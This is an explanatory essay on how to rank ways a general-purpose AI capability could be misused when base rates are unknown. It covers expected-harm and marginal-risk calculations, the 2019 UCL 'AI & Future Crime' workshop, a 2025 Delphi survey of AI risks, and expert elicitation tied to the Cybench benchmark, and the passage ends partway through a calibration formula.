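# Ranking the ways a general-purpose AI capability could be misused when base rates are unknown

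## What a ranking of misuse routes has to estimate

In the study of AI risk, misuse means a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. A general-purpose model that drafts sales letters can also draft fraudulent ones, and one that finds flaws in software can help both the company that fixes them and the criminal who exploits them. The developers of such systems, and the government institutes and outside researchers who examine them, have limited staff and time, so they have to rank harmful uses, explicitly or implicitly, to choose which to test for and guard against first.

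The items in the ranking are misuse routes, which are ways of turning a capability into harm, each specified by who acts, against whom and by what steps. One capability has many routes because each of those parts can vary separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combined a standard scale of attackers, running from hobbyists to nation states, with a list of infrastructure sectors and a list of attack types, and arrived at 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. It then cut the list, partly by dropping implausible combinations and partly by considering which kinds of attack had been common in the past. That second test requires base rates, which nobody has for many misuse routes. A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined population and period, before one knows anything about the particular case.

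### Why the base rates are missing

Some of the routes that worry evaluators most have no completed cases. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report in the *Threat Modeling* series from GovAI, an AI governance research institute, considers a cyberattack that blacks out about 100 million people in the United States for a week. That would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years does set an upper bound on how frequent they can be, but the bound is loose. If attempts occur at random at a steady rate, a true rate of one per decade and a true rate of one per millennium are both compatible, at the usual 95% level, with thirty years without an attempt.

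When misuse is common, secrecy makes it hard to count. Victims often keep quiet and attackers do not publish their failures, so attempts are even harder to count than successes. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. They scaled up victim surveys from Britain and the United States, added spending on defence, and estimated a cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. So even for a very common family of crimes, a careful study leaves a tenfold range for the total, before it is divided among routes.

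A base rate also reflects the period in which it was measured. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes how AI may fill gaps in attackers' knowledge, let them work at larger scale and open up new types of target. Each of these effects would change the population behind the old statistics. New records cannot yet replace those statistics. Murray and colleagues judged reports of incidents involving AI too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and warned that existing reports may be a poor guide to what new models do.

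The last difficulty is that attackers, unlike storms, can respond to what defenders believe, so a ranking can change which attack occurs. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the list avoids the top two because defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard. He carries out the third, and the ranking is wrong because he saw it. A different attacker, unsure what would work, tries whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed. The ranking is then right, but a list in random order would have been just as accurate, because the attacker would have followed that too.

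Keeping the ranking secret does not solve this. In Brown and Cox's second example, both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and the attacker can look into the plans before choosing. If there is nothing more to learn, the attacker always picks B. If the attacker can find out whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that it would not and the attacker picks A instead. If the attacker can investigate both plans, and prefers A when both would work, the chances are 30% for A, 42% for B and 28% for no attack. All of these probabilities are consistent with what the defender knows. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to a critic, Brown and Cox (2011) conclude that defenders cannot produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on knowledge they lack. This seems too strong for fraud, where thousands of offenders acting separately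 produce fairly stable totals, but it is hard to rebut for a route open to only a handful of groups.

### Expected harm

To compare unlike routes, analysts need a common scale, and the usual one is expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate this product for each route, as do Murray and colleagues. The three routes below illustrate the calculation. All the figures are invented.

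| Route | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against individuals | 100,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Intrusion into firms | 200 | 5% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Rare mass-harm attack | 0.01 | 2% | $50 billion | $10 million |

Fraud claims a thousand victims a year and intrusion ten, while the mass-harm attack succeeds once in 5,000 years on average, yet intrusion and mass harm tie on expected harm. If the rate of mass-harm attempts is 0.001 a year, that route's expected harm falls to $1 million and it drops to last place. If the rate is 0.1 a year, its expected harm is $100 million and it leads by a factor of ten. Nobody could tell these cases apart from thirty years without an attempt. An investigator could probably count fraud attempts to within a factor of two, which would put fraud's expected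 harm between $2.5 million and $10 million. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the rate of mass-harm attempts, which nobody can observe.

Rating each factor low, medium or high instead of using numbers makes matters worse, as Rozell (2015) explains in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*. Rozell's example scores two threats from 1 to 6 on three factors, where 3 and 4 count as medium and 5 and 6 as high. The first threat scores 3, 3 and 6, and the second scores 4, 4 and 4. The first ranks higher by label, because it has one "high" and the second has none, but the second ranks higher when the scores are multiplied, by 64 to 54. (Rozell mistakenly prints 36 instead of 54, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Rozell adds that a grid of likelihood against impact can do worse than chance when the least likely events have the largest impact, as is the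 case for the three invented routes.

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised a close variant of this formula that American agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. One problem, which Brown and Cox later explained, is that the factors are not independent. A patient attacker who waits until success is nearly certain makes fewer attempts, with a higher success rate, than an impatient attacker of the same skill. Multiplying one attacker's number of attempts by the other's success rate gives a result that describes neither.

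The harms from different routes may also be measured in different units. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. They avoid converting one into the other because the conversion would add a contestable number, but anyone who wants both on one list has to supply that number. For biology, they gave only the structure of the calculation because they found the evidence too thin to put values on the attempts or the harm.

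### Marginal risk

A developer deciding about a model needs to know its marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm with the tools already available. The difference comes from uplift, the change that having the model makes to an attacker's success, speed, volume or choice of target.

In this example, the table above describes the world with the AI system. The world without it has 40,000 fraud attempts, 180 intrusion attempts, and a 1.9% chance of success for the mass-harm attack, with everything else the same. These figures are also invented.

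| Route | Without the AI system | With the AI system | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against individuals | $2 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| Intrusion into firms | $9 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Rare mass-harm attack | $9.5 million | $10 million | $0.5 million |

Fraud moves from last place to first, but this order is fragile too. If the chance of a successful mass-harm attack without the system were 1%, its marginal risk would be $5 million and mass harm would rank first. That is a difference of only 0.9 percentage points in the estimated success rate of an attack that nobody has carried out.

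Real estimates show the same sensitivity. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year to their baseline, and a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion. They also conclude that the data are too incomplete to directly detect incremental rises caused by AI. A small percentage rise in a common, poorly measured crime can therefore outweigh a dramatic rise in a rare one and go undetected.

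Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. About $49.7 billion of that comes from commodity crime such as phishing and common malware, and about $18.3 billion from more capable attackers. These figures are illustrative priors, and they leave out what AI does for defenders. Including it could change the ranking as well as the totals, because the authors think defensive AI is most mature against commodity crime. On their figures, if defensive AI cancelled more than about 63% of the commodity harm and none of the rest, the more capable attackers would rank first.

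A ranking also needs a baseline against which to measure the risk a model adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compared models whose weights anyone can download with pre-existing technologies, and found the research of the time insufficient to characterise the marginal risk. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical misuse uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Others compare a new model with models already released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that, by this standard, a model adds very little risk if it repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

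*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a baseline which moves with the market could let the total risk from AI grow exponentially, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar point about absolute risk rising undetected. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, each increase looks modest, but the total ends up 2.6 times as high. Two evaluators who use different baselines may also produce different rankings even if they agree on all the facts.

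### Why an order can be more reliable than its numbers

A ranking can still be worth more than the estimates that went into it. To order two routes, an analyst needs only the ratio of their harms, and an error that multiplies both by the same amount leaves the ratio alone. In the model that Anterola and colleagues built, every dollar figure scales with the $500 billion estimate of total cybercrime. If the truth is $100 billion, each route's harm shrinks to a fifth and the order stays put. (A comparison with a fixed limit, say $1 billion, gets no such protection.)

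This can be made exact. Suppose the uncertainty about each route's harm is log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. That is a natural first choice for a product of uncertain factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Then

P(A exceeds B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB))

where μA and μB are the logarithms of the two medians, σA and σB are the standard deviations on the log scale, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula follows from the fact that the difference between two jointly normal quantities is itself normal, with the variance under the root. The term with ρ takes out the part of the error that both routes share.

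If the estimate of each route's harm has a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between a tenth of the median and ten times the median, which is very poor knowledge. When two routes' medians are ten times apart, the route with the higher median is still the more harmful one with probability 76% if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), and 94% if ρ = 0.8. When the medians are only a factor of two apart, the probabilities are 58% and 68%, so shared error improves the ranking much less when the medians are close.

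In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used an equation of this form, including the correlation, for people comparing weights or samples of handwriting. He observed that a judge in a generous mood rates both samples too high, so the two errors are positively correlated. The correlation can also be negative, when the excellence of one sample makes the other look worse. Both effects can influence an expert who rates misuse routes side by side.

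The value of ρ for a given pair of routes is itself a judgement. Estimates for two kinds of consumer fraud depend on the same surveys and the same guesses about under-reporting, so their errors should largely cancel. Estimates for fraud and a mass-harm attack have little in common except the estimate of what the AI system can do. A ranking within a family of crimes is therefore more reliable than a ranking across families, but evaluators usually need the ranking across families. Even perfectly correlated errors cancel completely only when they are the same size, so a shared error can still distort the ranking if it affects one route much more than the other.

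The formula identifies the route that is probably more harmful, but another route may have the higher expected harm. The mean of a log-normal quantity lies above its median, and the gap widens quickly with uncertainty. For a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the mean is about 14 times the median. Suppose route A has a median harm of $10 million and that much uncertainty, while route B has a median of $50 million and half as much uncertainty on the log scale. If the errors are independent, B is more harmful than A with probability 73%, but the expected harm is about $142 million for A and $97 million for B. An analyst has to state whether the routes are ranked by which is probably worse or by expected harm, because the choice depends on the decision rule.

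### Where one route ends and the next begins

The ranking also depends on how the routes are divided. In the first table, intrusion into firms stands at $10 million and fraud at $5 million. If intrusion is split by victim into hospitals at $4 million, manufacturers at $3 million and everyone else at $3 million, fraud outranks every form of intrusion, even though the total for intrusion is still $10 million. Merging routes has the opposite effect, and a broad enough category can reach the top of almost any list.

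Some ways of dividing misuse into routes also distort the estimates. Anterola and colleagues treat phishing and the exploitation of a software flaw as alternative ways into a network. If the first works 30% of the time and the second 20% (invented figures), and the two are independent, an attacker who can try both gets in 44% of the time. Listing them as separate routes, each with its own attacker, leaves out the attacker who tries both. The opposite mistake is to count harm twice. Stolen passwords are a harm in their own right and also a way into a ransomware attack, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model adds such routes together. They also acknowledge that they fitted the split among their ten routes to sum to the $500 billion total, so the dominance of commodity crime is a modelling choice and not a finding.

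The list of misuse routes also influences the experts' estimates. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed in five studies that people who assign probabilities to a set of events lean towards giving each listed event an equal share. Somebody with no knowledge of the subject would give fraud a quarter of the probability if it appeared beside three kinds of intrusion, and half if it appeared beside a single entry called "intrusion". Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. A recent replication by Ding and Feldman of a related 2003 study, with 603 participants, supports the general finding but found mostly weaker effects. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that, of eleven effects, seven went in the same direction as the original but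 were weaker, one matched it, and two could not be distinguished from zero. The bias should be worst where base rates are missing, because experts there have the least reason to depart from equal shares.

There is no neutral list of misuse routes. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, argue that choosing categories involves value judgments, and that in principle it would be useful to rank the same hazards several times under different groupings. They doubted that agencies would have the money or patience to do this. Analysts ranking misuse routes could do a simpler version by regrouping their existing estimates by attacker, then by victim, and checking which routes stay near the top.

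### Scoring a ranking

Pairwise accuracy measures how good a ranking is by the share of pairs of routes it places in the right order, regardless of the size of the estimates. Ten routes make 45 pairs, so a ranking that gets 36 of them right scores 80%. A random order scores 50% on average. Before the truth is known, an analyst can compute the expected score by averaging, over all pairs, the probability that the route ranked higher is the more harmful one. If every pair were like the example with medians ten times apart, the expected score would be 76% with independent errors and 94% with ρ = 0.8.

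The score requires a true order for comparison. For misuse, that usually means later records or better estimates, which have gaps of their own. The score also treats all mistakes alike, so swapping routes worth $5 million and $6 million lowers it as much as swapping routes worth $1 million and $100 million. It also depends on how the routes are divided. Suppose a ranking of three routes reverses the top two and correctly puts a minor route last. It has two of three pairs right, or 67%. If the minor route is split into five smaller ones, all ranked correctly below the top two, the score rises to 20 of 21 pairs, or 95%, even though the top two are still reversed.

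## Expert workshops and surveys that rank misuse

When nobody has counted attempts or successes, evaluators can ask experts to rank misuses directly. A panel can consider crimes that have never happened, and a two-day panel costs far less than testing every route experimentally. But the answers depend heavily on the procedure. A 2019 workshop in London and a 2025 online survey of 272 experts used very different procedures to address similar questions. Enough time has passed since the workshop to compare its ranking with later events.

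### The London workshop

University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop called "AI & Future Crime" in February 2019. Of the 31 delegates, 14 were academics and 7 came from companies in technology, finance and retail. The other 10 came from the public sector, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. The organisers had collected possible crimes from research papers, news reports and fiction. Delegates worked in groups of four to six, each with a mix of backgrounds, and could add crimes of their own.

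Each group judged the crimes on four dimensions. Harm meant damage to victims or society. Criminal profit meant how far the crime would achieve the offender's aim, such as making money, spreading terror or ruining someone's reputation. Achievability covered the technology, data and engineering the crime would need. Defeatability, despite its name, was higher for crimes that are harder to prevent or detect. The groups judged each dimension separately, so they rated harm as if the crime would succeed, which makes that rating similar to an estimate of damage per success. No dimension covered the number of attempts, although profit is a rough indicator of it because lucrative crimes attract more offenders.

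The groups recorded their judgements by q-sorting, a method from psychology in which people place items on a fixed, bell-shaped grid. The UCL grid had seven columns with room for 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes, and each group filled one grid per dimension with sticky notes. Only one crime could be ranked most harmful, and four had to share the middle column. The fixed shape saves effort because a group can concentrate on the extremes without arguing over which of two middling crimes is slightly worse.

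The drawback of a q-sorting grid is that it keeps the order but discards the size of the differences. In the previous section's invented table, damage per success runs from $5,000 to $50 billion, a factor of ten million. The routes at those two extremes could be at most six columns apart on the grid. Two routes on a list of milder crimes could also be six columns apart, even if their damage differed only by a factor of ten.

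After the workshop, the organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same and averaged the results across the six groups. They rescaled each dimension to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then combined the four:

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The sum of achievability and defeatability represents the likelihood that the crime succeeds, and the sum of harm and profit represents its impact. The formula takes the smaller sum, so a crime scores high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging. If the organisers had added the two sums instead, a very large impact could have offset a low likelihood. These three routes, with invented scores, show how much the choice matters.

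| Route | Achievability | Defeatability | Harm | Profit | Minimum of the two sums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake product reviews | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| Attack on a power grid | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.6 |

The minimum puts the fraud first and the grid attack last, and the total exactly reverses the order. The total more closely resembles expected harm, because if the scores were logarithms of probability and damage, adding them would be equivalent to multiplying probability by damage. Under the minimum, when likelihood is the lower of a route's two sums, worse consequences do not change its score, which is a serious defect for ranking rare disasters. This rule probably lowered the rank of one of the real entries, "market bombing", a deliberate attempt to crash financial markets. Delegates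 considered it harmful and profitable but very hard to carry out.

The ranking also depends on where the formula counts profit. An offender's expected profit affects how many people attempt a crime, which is a good reason to count it towards likelihood. Doing so in the invented example changes the minimum to 0.7 for the grid attack, 0.4 for the fraud and −0.4 for the reviews, which moves the grid attack from last place to first. The UCL team acknowledged that it was unclear how to weight the dimensions and called its approach only broadly indicative.

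### The workshop's ranking and later events

Six crimes were in the highest group: impersonation by fake audio or video, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Impersonation ranked first overall. Learning-based cyberattacks were in the medium group, along with military robots, attack drones and five other crimes. AI-assisted stalking was in the low group, and forgery of art and music ranked last. The abstract of the UCL team's article gives 18 categories, but the article's text and UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), both describe 20.

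The delegates considered misuse up to 15 years ahead, to about 2034, so any assessment of their ranking in late 2026 is interim. No complete record exists of the harm from each category to compare with the ranking. For several categories, though, enough has happened to suggest whether the delegates placed them too high or too low.

Of the misuses ranked, impersonation has the strongest later evidence to support its position. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. The case shows that impersonation for money can work against a large firm, though the delegates had expected it to be easiest against individuals, such as elderly parents who receive a video call from a fake child.

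The high ranking of driverless vehicles looks like the clearest mistake so far. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but no widely reported attack has used one as a weapon. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 drove a rented pickup truck himself. The UCL team had noted that an attacker would need the skill to override a driverless car's safety systems, and that existing street barriers should stop such a car as well as any other. The category still reached the top group, probably because the delegates rated the total harm of a vehicle attack rather than the harm AI would add. It would have ranked much lower by that marginal risk.

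AI-written fake news is harder to score. AI companies' misuse reports show that propagandists use language models, so the delegates were right that it was achievable. They rated its harm above average largely because it might influence political events such as elections, and that effect is very difficult to separate from everything else that influences voters.

Learning-based cyberattacks now look ranked too low. The delegates were unsure whether criminals could achieve them, and the UCL team had in mind software that would learn by trial and error to probe many systems in parallel. The capability came instead from general-purpose language models that write and run code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attempted intrusions at about thirty organisations. On present evidence, intrusion surely belongs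 above driverless vehicles. It is less clear whether it belongs above tailored phishing, because in the illustrative figures from Anterola and colleagues, commodity crime, including phishing, accounts for more of the added harm than more capable attackers do.

The most serious omission was synthetic sexual imagery, which had no category of its own. It could have fitted under impersonation or blackmail, but the UCL team described those crimes mainly in terms of fraud, politics and extortion. Later in 2019, soon after the workshop, the firm Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and classed 96% as pornography made without consent. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale.

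A separate category for sexual images might not have ranked high even if someone had proposed it. Delegates rated the harm of AI-assisted stalking as low because each case centres on one person, and the UCL team saw no meaningful way to do it at scale. The same reasoning would have counted against sexual images, and it turned out to be wrong because software that easily makes one such image can make millions. Rating harm this way also mixes up the damage per success, which can be great in stalking, with the number of successes.

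The UCL team noted that current events had clearly shaped the ratings, at least in part, and mentioned worries about electoral interference and disinformation. During the workshop, news broke that OpenAI considered its text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. The team's article cites that story as evidence that AI-written fake news is highly achievable. Lorry and car attacks in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York were also recent. Drone sightings had shut Gatwick airport two months before the workshop, but attack drones still finished in the medium group because delegates thought physical barriers would often stop them.

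### How a Delphi study works

The workshop groups reached joint judgements by discussion, so a confident or senior delegate could sway everyone else. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is designed to let experts exchange reasons without that pressure. Experts answer privately and explain their answers. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the anonymous explanations, and each expert may revise their answer. This repeats for several rounds. An expert who misread a definition can correct the mistake, and one with unusual knowledge can share it without relying on status.

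Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three survey rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. Each expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings and one another's comments, with AI-written summaries. The survey also filled in each person's previous answers, which saved a lot of work but means that an unchanged rating may reflect either conviction or a lack of time.

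The study covered 24 risks, including job losses, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Only three were in the domain of deliberate misuse: cyberattacks and weapons, disinformation and surveillance, and fraud and manipulation. Participants rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so the panels for these three had 84, 96 and 93 people, respectively. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the question, which asked how likely each level of harm was to occur from a given risk between 2025 and 2030.

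Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. The experts divided the points separately for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

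### Where misuse came out

The cyberattacks and weapons category had a mean severity of 3.49 under business as usual, tied for highest with "dangerous capabilities" and competition between developers. The experts gave it a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, or 12% with pragmatic mitigations. The other two misuse categories, disinformation and fraud, ranked outside the top five, and each had between a 5% and 10% chance of catastrophic harm with mitigations. False information ranked in the top five, but that category covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently.

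The order changed when experts in every speciality could name up to three risks that concerned them most. The cyberattacks and weapons category still led, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, but disinformation rose to third with 22.1%. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may care about things the severity scale misses. Fraud was not among the five most common choices.

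The result for cyberattacks differs from the London workshop's, at least partly because AI capabilities have grown. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, cited rapid progress in coding and hacking and society's dependence on software in an interview with Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Both factors are good evidence that attackers can do more, but they don't show how many will try or how often they will succeed.

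The severity score also differs from expected harm more than it appears to. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* averages the level numbers, weighted by the points, so a risk with 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% on the five levels scores 2.55. But the scale is roughly logarithmic: the upper limits for financial loss are $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion, and the catastrophic level starts at $100 billion. A risk that is certain to cause severe harm (level 4) scores 4, while one with an even chance of negligible (level 1) or catastrophic (level 5) harm scores 3. Yet the first costs at most $10 billion, and the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. Like the workshop's minimum, the average favours routes with predictable harm over routes with a small chance of disaster.

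The bias towards equal shares that Fox and Clemen found may also have influenced the probabilities. An expert who gives each of the five severity levels 20 points produces a mean severity of 3 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. The 21% for cyberattacks is close to what complete ignorance would produce, although the experts may have had good reasons for it. The lower figures for other risks show that they did not always split the points evenly. The bias would raise small probabilities of catastrophe and bring the estimates for the 24 risks closer together.

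The written comments reveal a larger problem. One expert stated that attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, the rate at which losses reach $100 billion in five years. Another stated that AI-enabled financial scams also cost more than $20 billion a year. Anyone who accepts those figures should put the probability of catastrophic harm near 100%. The claim about cyberattacks is plausible. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, as Lukosiute and colleagues estimate, AI would need to play a part in only 4% of it to reach $20 billion. The panel's average of 21% must therefore combine answers to different questions. Some experts counted the total harm over five years from crimes that involve AI. Others may have considered a single disaster, or only the harm that would not have happened without AI.

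When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study's results, the commenter Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they would barely change, the experts may have been describing dangers merely associated with AI. The study has no scenario without AI, so nobody can calculate AI's marginal risk from it.

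The severity scale also had no level for financial losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ended, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" began, because the researchers had raised the top threshold after a pilot test. Under the $500 billion estimate, a 2% rise in cybercrime would cost $50 billion over five years, so an expert who expected that rise could not have chosen a correct level.

### Broad categories and a single capability

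A developer whose new model is unusually good at finding software flaws has to decide which misuse to test for first. Criminals might use the model to hold hospitals to ransom, a government might use it for espionage, and a terrorist group might use it to attack a power grid. All three fall under the study's category of cyberattacks and weapons, which also includes bioweapons and autonomous weapons, so the category's high rank doesn't help the developer choose among them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category ranges from national weapons programmes to lone actors with off-the-shelf tools. They kept it broad because dividing it further would have made the survey too long.

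Misuse of persuasive writing is hard to rank because it falls into several categories. A model that writes convincing messages can be used for a romance scam, which counts as fraud, or a propaganda campaign, which counts as disinformation. Persuasion also falls under "dangerous capabilities", as do weapons development and cyber-offence. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and the category for cyberattacks and weapons, so adding up the categories would count some of the harm twice.

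The "cyberattacks and weapons" category may also rank high partly because it merges several kinds of misuse. The survey's instructions made this more likely, because experts were to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm. Because each category gets a single rank, a serious kind of misuse can also be hard to see in a lower-ranked category. Synthetic sexual images, for example, which the London workshop had left without a category, appear in the Delphi study as one example under fraud and manipulation, next to plagiarism and financial impersonation.

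The workshop's list was more useful in this respect because it separated tailored phishing from blackmail and fake reviews. But it rarely specified the attacker or the victim, and the UCL team found that differences in scale and specificity made the crimes hard to compare. Broad rankings can help an organisation divide staff between areas such as cyber and biological misuse. Evaluators choosing among ways to misuse one capability need a second exercise with a narrower list, an explicit baseline and a separate question about the number of attempts. Numerical elicitation, in which experts estimate each factor of a risk model, covers much of this directly.

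### What agreement among experts can show

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus only for ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it, so the study did not establish a consensus on which misuse is worst. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and a minimum share to fall exactly on it (over 60% in the main text but over 50% in the supplement). For severity, they reported averages, and they note that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic harm. An average of 21% could mean that every expert chose about 21%, or that about a fifth chose 100% and the rest chose 0%.

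Even real agreement may amount to less evidence than the number of experts suggests. If *n* experts are equally reliable and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. The formula comes from setting the variance of the correlated average equal to that of an independent one. For the 84 people who rated cyberattacks and weapons, a correlation of 0.1 gives the equivalent of about nine independent experts, and a correlation of 0.5 gives two. Nobody knows the true correlation, but people who read the same incident reports and use the same models probably share many errors. The Delphi process itself adds to the correlation after the opening round, when everyone sees the same histograms and comments.

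Saeri and colleagues calculated the interval for cyberattacks and weapons, 15.1% to 27.5%, by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers they already had. The interval shows how much the average might move with a different selection of similar experts. It does not account for errors that the experts share. If the whole field overestimates the danger, a larger panel would narrow the interval but leave the average too high.

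People who answer a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The researchers invited 826 experts, either directly or after other participants nominated them, and 163 of these completed the survey. Other participants put themselves forward. Only 12 participants worked in government, whereas the London workshop had 10 public-sector delegates out of 31, and so a much larger share of people likely to see criminal cases at work. Saeri and colleagues also warn that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. Researchers can check this pattern only with forecasts whose outcomes are known.

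Agreement among experts is most informative when they reach it from different evidence. If a fraud investigator who has handled cases and an engineer who has tested the models both rank voice cloning above fake reviews, they are less likely to be making the same mistake than two engineers who agree. Organisers could show whether professions agree by collecting rankings before participants see each other's answers, then publishing each profession's rankings separately. The UCL team deliberately mixed professions within each group and had too little data to analyse how the groups differed, so its results don't show whether police officers and academics would have ranked the misuses the same way.

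## Risk models built from expert estimates

A risk model divides a misuse route into factors, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success at each step, and experts estimate a value for each. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has built such models for cyberattacks, starting with a single step of one attack.

### One benchmark, one step of an attack

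*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes criminals who trick an employee of a very large American company with targeted emails, install malware, spread through the network and then steal data or demand a ransom. The experts had to estimate only the chance that the criminals develop and deploy the malware. Forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

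The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, to specify how capable the criminals' AI system was. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each puzzle, which gives a rough order of difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle the AI system could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that system's help.

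The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Only seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question, and the team discarded answers from two who had misread the question.

The experts had worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged even though they received the same material. On the fourth puzzle, the three people still answering in one group finished at 55% to 60%, and the two in the other group both finished at 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a system that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The second group thought that real malware development is messier than competition puzzles. Discussion had led each group to a shared view, so the panel provided closer to two independent opinions than seven. More puzzles would not settle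 this disagreement, because it concerns what solving a puzzle implies about crime.

### The IDEA protocol

The pilot followed the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method in which the experts also talk to one another. The letters stand for its four steps. Experts *investigate* the question and answer it alone, *discuss* the answers as a group, and *estimate* again in private. The organisers then *aggregate* the second answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree.

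Experts in the pilot gave a single probability, but in the full protocol each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. An expert might answer 20%, 60%, 35% and "80% sure". People asked for a 90% range tend to give one that is too narrow. Letting them choose the limits first and then state their confidence is meant to reduce this error. The organisers can convert the answers to a common form by fitting a probability curve to each expert's numbers.

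The simplest way to aggregate is to count every expert equally, as SaferAI does. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. The three values make four bands. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in them. Cooke's calibration score measures how well the results fit this pattern:

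calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

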